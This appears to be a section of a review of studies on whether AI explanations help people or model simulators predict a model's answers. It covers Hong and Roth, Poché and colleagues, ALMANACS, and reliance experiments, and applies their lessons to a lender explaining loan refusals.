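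These figures don't establish which kind of text explanation is best, because the simulator's prompt contained only the two questions and the first answer, not the passage. An explanation that mentions facts from the passage therefore gives the simulator information that the explained model already had. For example, one question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the simulator predicted that the model would answer 1890. The model's chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with this explanation the simulator correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. The simulator had learned what was in the passage, but not necessarily how the model uses it.

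Two of Hong and Roth's other results support this reading. A sentence picked at random from the passage gave a gain of 4.5 points for Llama, although it has no special connection to the model's answer. They also trained a small model, the student, to imitate each explained model's answers, with or without its explanations as extra training material. The student then answered new questions with the passage but no explanation. Quoted sentences gave gains of −1.0, 0.0 and 0.2 points in this test, compared with 10 to 17 points in the first.

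Chain of thought did better, improving the student's imitation of Llama by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3. For Mistral, though, reasons written after the answer improved imitation slightly more, by 4.3 points.

Hong and Roth also gave the simulator one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model:

| Source of the reasoning | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
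|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Each model's own reasoning predicted its answers best, but another model's reasoning gave 79% to 98% of the gain. This matches the result of swapping explanations in the study of 18 models, but here the shared part probably includes much of the passage.

The advantage of chain of thought doesn't hold in other settings either. In the study of 18 models, the researchers compared the Qwen 3 models' private reasoning, which averaged 722 words, with the explanations the models wrote for users, which averaged 135. The explanations gave the larger gain. In Hong and Roth's experiment, a chain of thought averaged only 31 to 36 words, about the length of an ordinary explanation. A reader can use a brief chain of reasoning more easily than one that runs to several hundred words.

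### People as simulators

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth asked people and models to predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. They used seven methods to produce the related questions. Some methods had a language model write a new question, and others made a controlled change, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a supporting fact.

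The 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers with 61.4% accuracy without explanations and 63.4% with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Each accuracy figure covers 700 questions, so the gain is about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. The normalised gain is about 5%. Adding a supporting fact produced the largest gain, from 76% to 82%, but accuracy fell from 56% to 54% on questions GPT-3.5 had written.

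Participants also wrote down how they made their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied to the new question. For example, an explanation that mentioned free school lunches for eligible students helped someone predict the model's answer to whether few students are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people away from a correct prediction. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and wrongly used this to predict the model's answer about police officers.

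Explanations helped the model simulators far more than they helped people. Averaged over the methods, they raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker simulator and 15 for a stronger one. Reasons written after the answer did slightly better than chain of thought with both. Some of the gain may come from simulators being more willing to answer after reading an explanation. They could decline to predict, and refusals seem to have counted as errors, since on one kind of question the weaker simulator was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing.

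The model simulators were also poor substitutes for people. On the questions that both answered, their predictions agreed with the participants' about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. So a lender can't use a model simulator to find out whether A will understand a refusal.

### Simulators that don't need the explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model can do well on such tests without using the explanations. They tested explanations of classifiers that sort film reviews, news and short biographies. The language model first saw example texts with the classifier's outputs and explanations, then predicted the classifier's output on new texts. The explanations were important words, short written reasons, or concepts, which are lists of words that describe a feature inside the classifier.

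They balanced the new texts so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A simulator that ignored the classifier and always chose the correct label would score 50%. But simulators that saw only the task description and the names of the classes scored over 70% on several datasets. Out of 100 texts, the classifier got only 50 right, so these simulators must also have predicted at least 20 of its 50 mistakes, presumably because the same texts confuse both the simulators and the classifier.

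Adding examples and explanations changed few predictions. On film reviews from one dataset, the simulators chose the correct label nearly every time, whatever else was in the prompt. Explanations slightly helped three of the four simulators and hurt the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the simulator predicted whether the classifier would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. One method described the concept for dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another used "Scholarship" and "Professor", although that concept counts against the class. Both methods scored 71.2%.

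Renaming the classes, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", is meant to stop the simulator from using its own idea of a surgeon, but Poché and colleagues show that it creates another shortcut. In their tests, an explanation that gave only the hidden class name, such as "surgeon" for Class 0, beat every real method, even though it contains no information about how the classifier decides. Once the simulator knows what Class 0 stands for, it can solve the task itself. If the lender renamed its outputs "X" and "Y", the explanation "Y, because this person is too risky to lend to" would have the same effect.

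The first problem only partly affects the study of 18 models. The explained models were right on only about 58% of the questions that have a correct answer, so a simulator that just solved the task would have predicted about 58% of their answers. Simulators' actual accuracy without explanations was 64% to 75%. The gain from explanations is measured against this baseline, so any skill a simulator has without the explanation can hide the explanation's value but can't create a gain by itself. A gain could still come from facts or rules of thumb that would help anyone do the task, and the small loss from swapping in another model's explanation suggests that much of it did.

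Hong and Roth's reading test is more vulnerable to this problem. Their explanations leaked parts of the passage, much as the renamed classes leaked their meaning. A strong model also often knows the correct answers to the questions in their January study, which may be why the stronger simulator gained only half as much as the weaker one.

Poché and colleagues recommend several safeguards:

- Include more cases that the explained model gets wrong, since these separate its behaviour from the correct answer.
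- Add a baseline that only leaks the label, and distrust any method that can't beat it.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test with enough random seeds, and report the size of the effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from its training. The clearest gains in their own tests came from sorting texts by easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

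They tested simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones may use explanations better.

A lender rarely knows which of its model's refusals are wrong, but it can include applications on which the model and an experienced loan officer disagree. Based on the other studies, the lender should also show the simulator everything the explained model saw, including the covering letter, and repeat the test with an explanation from another model that also refused A. If the second explanation helps the simulator as much, the first gives it no information specific to the lender's model.

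Even with these precautions, results on tables may not extend to ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* ran the same kind of test on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two untrained models gave no gain with any of five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, even though one of the explained models had 397 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that the tasks may explain why these results differ from the positive ones.

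### Nearest examples and counterfactuals in the same test

Most of this evidence concerns text explanations. *ALMANACS* (2023) ran an automated version of the test on four explanation methods, including counterfactuals and written reasons, for two language models, Vicuna 7B and a smaller one. Averaged over all topics, none of the methods beat the control without explanations. Both models are now old and weak, but *ALMANACS* remains the most direct test of counterfactual explanations for language models.

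*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested people on film reviews and tabular data, using explanation methods that included prototypes, which are typical examples, and paths across a decision boundary, which resemble counterfactuals. The boundary method works with any model. The prototype method is a neural network that both makes the prediction and explains it, so a lender can't use it to explain the model it already has.

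For nearest examples, the closest evidence is the earlier study in which people predicted a baseball classifier's outputs. Its results amount to a normalised gain of 21%. Poché and colleagues also included a baseline in which the simulator saw only example texts and the classifier's outputs on them. These examples changed few predictions, but the researchers hadn't chosen them for their similarity to the text in question. Nobody in these studies gave a simulator the nearest examples for a large language model's answer.

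The test also favours text explanations by design, because it rewards an explanation for covering many cases. "If A's income had been 30, the model would have approved the loan" is true. A simulator that relied on it would correctly predict approval for the related applicant with an income of 33 and refusal for the two whom the model refused. But it would probably predict refusal for the applicant with 5 years in the job, whom the model approved. It would get three of four right, a normalised gain of 0.50, while the sentence that names both conditions gets 1.00. A counterfactual can therefore get a perfect score on the test for counterfactuals and still score lower than a text explanation on this one. Adding the second counterfactual, about years in the job, would close the gap.

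With nearest examples, the lender also has to keep the related inputs out of the pool that the examples come from. If the examples shown for A include the applicant with an income of 27, the simulator can read off that applicant's answer, and the gain then comes from copying.

### Predicting the model and relying on it

A loan officer may also read an explanation to decide whether to rely on the model's advice. An explanation can help the officer predict the model but not make this decision, or the reverse. For example, an officer who can predict every refusal may still not know which refusals are mistakes.

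Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured how people rely on AI when solving visual puzzles that ask them to work out a missing panel. In their first study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the answer and rose only after the explanation, as it had for the people who predicted GPT-4.

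Their second study gave 100 people ten puzzles each, and the AI answered four of the ten wrong. Error recovery is the share of those wrong answers that a person rejected in favour of the right one. It was 16.2% (13 of 80) for the 20 people who saw a written explanation and 37.5% (30 of 80) for the 20 who saw the AI's probability for each option.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant in the revised paper (p = 0.055), and the groups saw answers from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and explanations for one group, while a small network trained on such puzzles supplied the answers and probabilities for the other. The small network's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

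A third study, with 80 people and logic questions from the US law school admission test, gave the opposite result:

| What people saw with GPT-5's answer | Followed correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

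The differences in accuracy were significant. Cohen and colleagues also report a significant difference in recovery, but with the same test statistic as for accuracy, which may be a copying error. The reversal may have occurred partly because GPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which made the probabilities uninformative here.

Another likely reason is that people can check a verbal argument. If GPT-5's explanation of a logic question contains a gap, a careful reader can notice it and reject the answer, even if the explanation had nothing to do with how GPT-5 chose the answer. High error recovery is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. The loan officer can't check a decision this way, because "Refused because of the missed payment" contains no argument to verify, and the officer can't look up whether A would have repaid.

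Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, studied tasks closer to lending. They asked 320 people to predict whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters of them also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, but they found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.44). The explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. An officer who reads the model's reasons for refusing A may therefore be more likely to confirm the refusal, but no better at spotting refusals that should be overturned.
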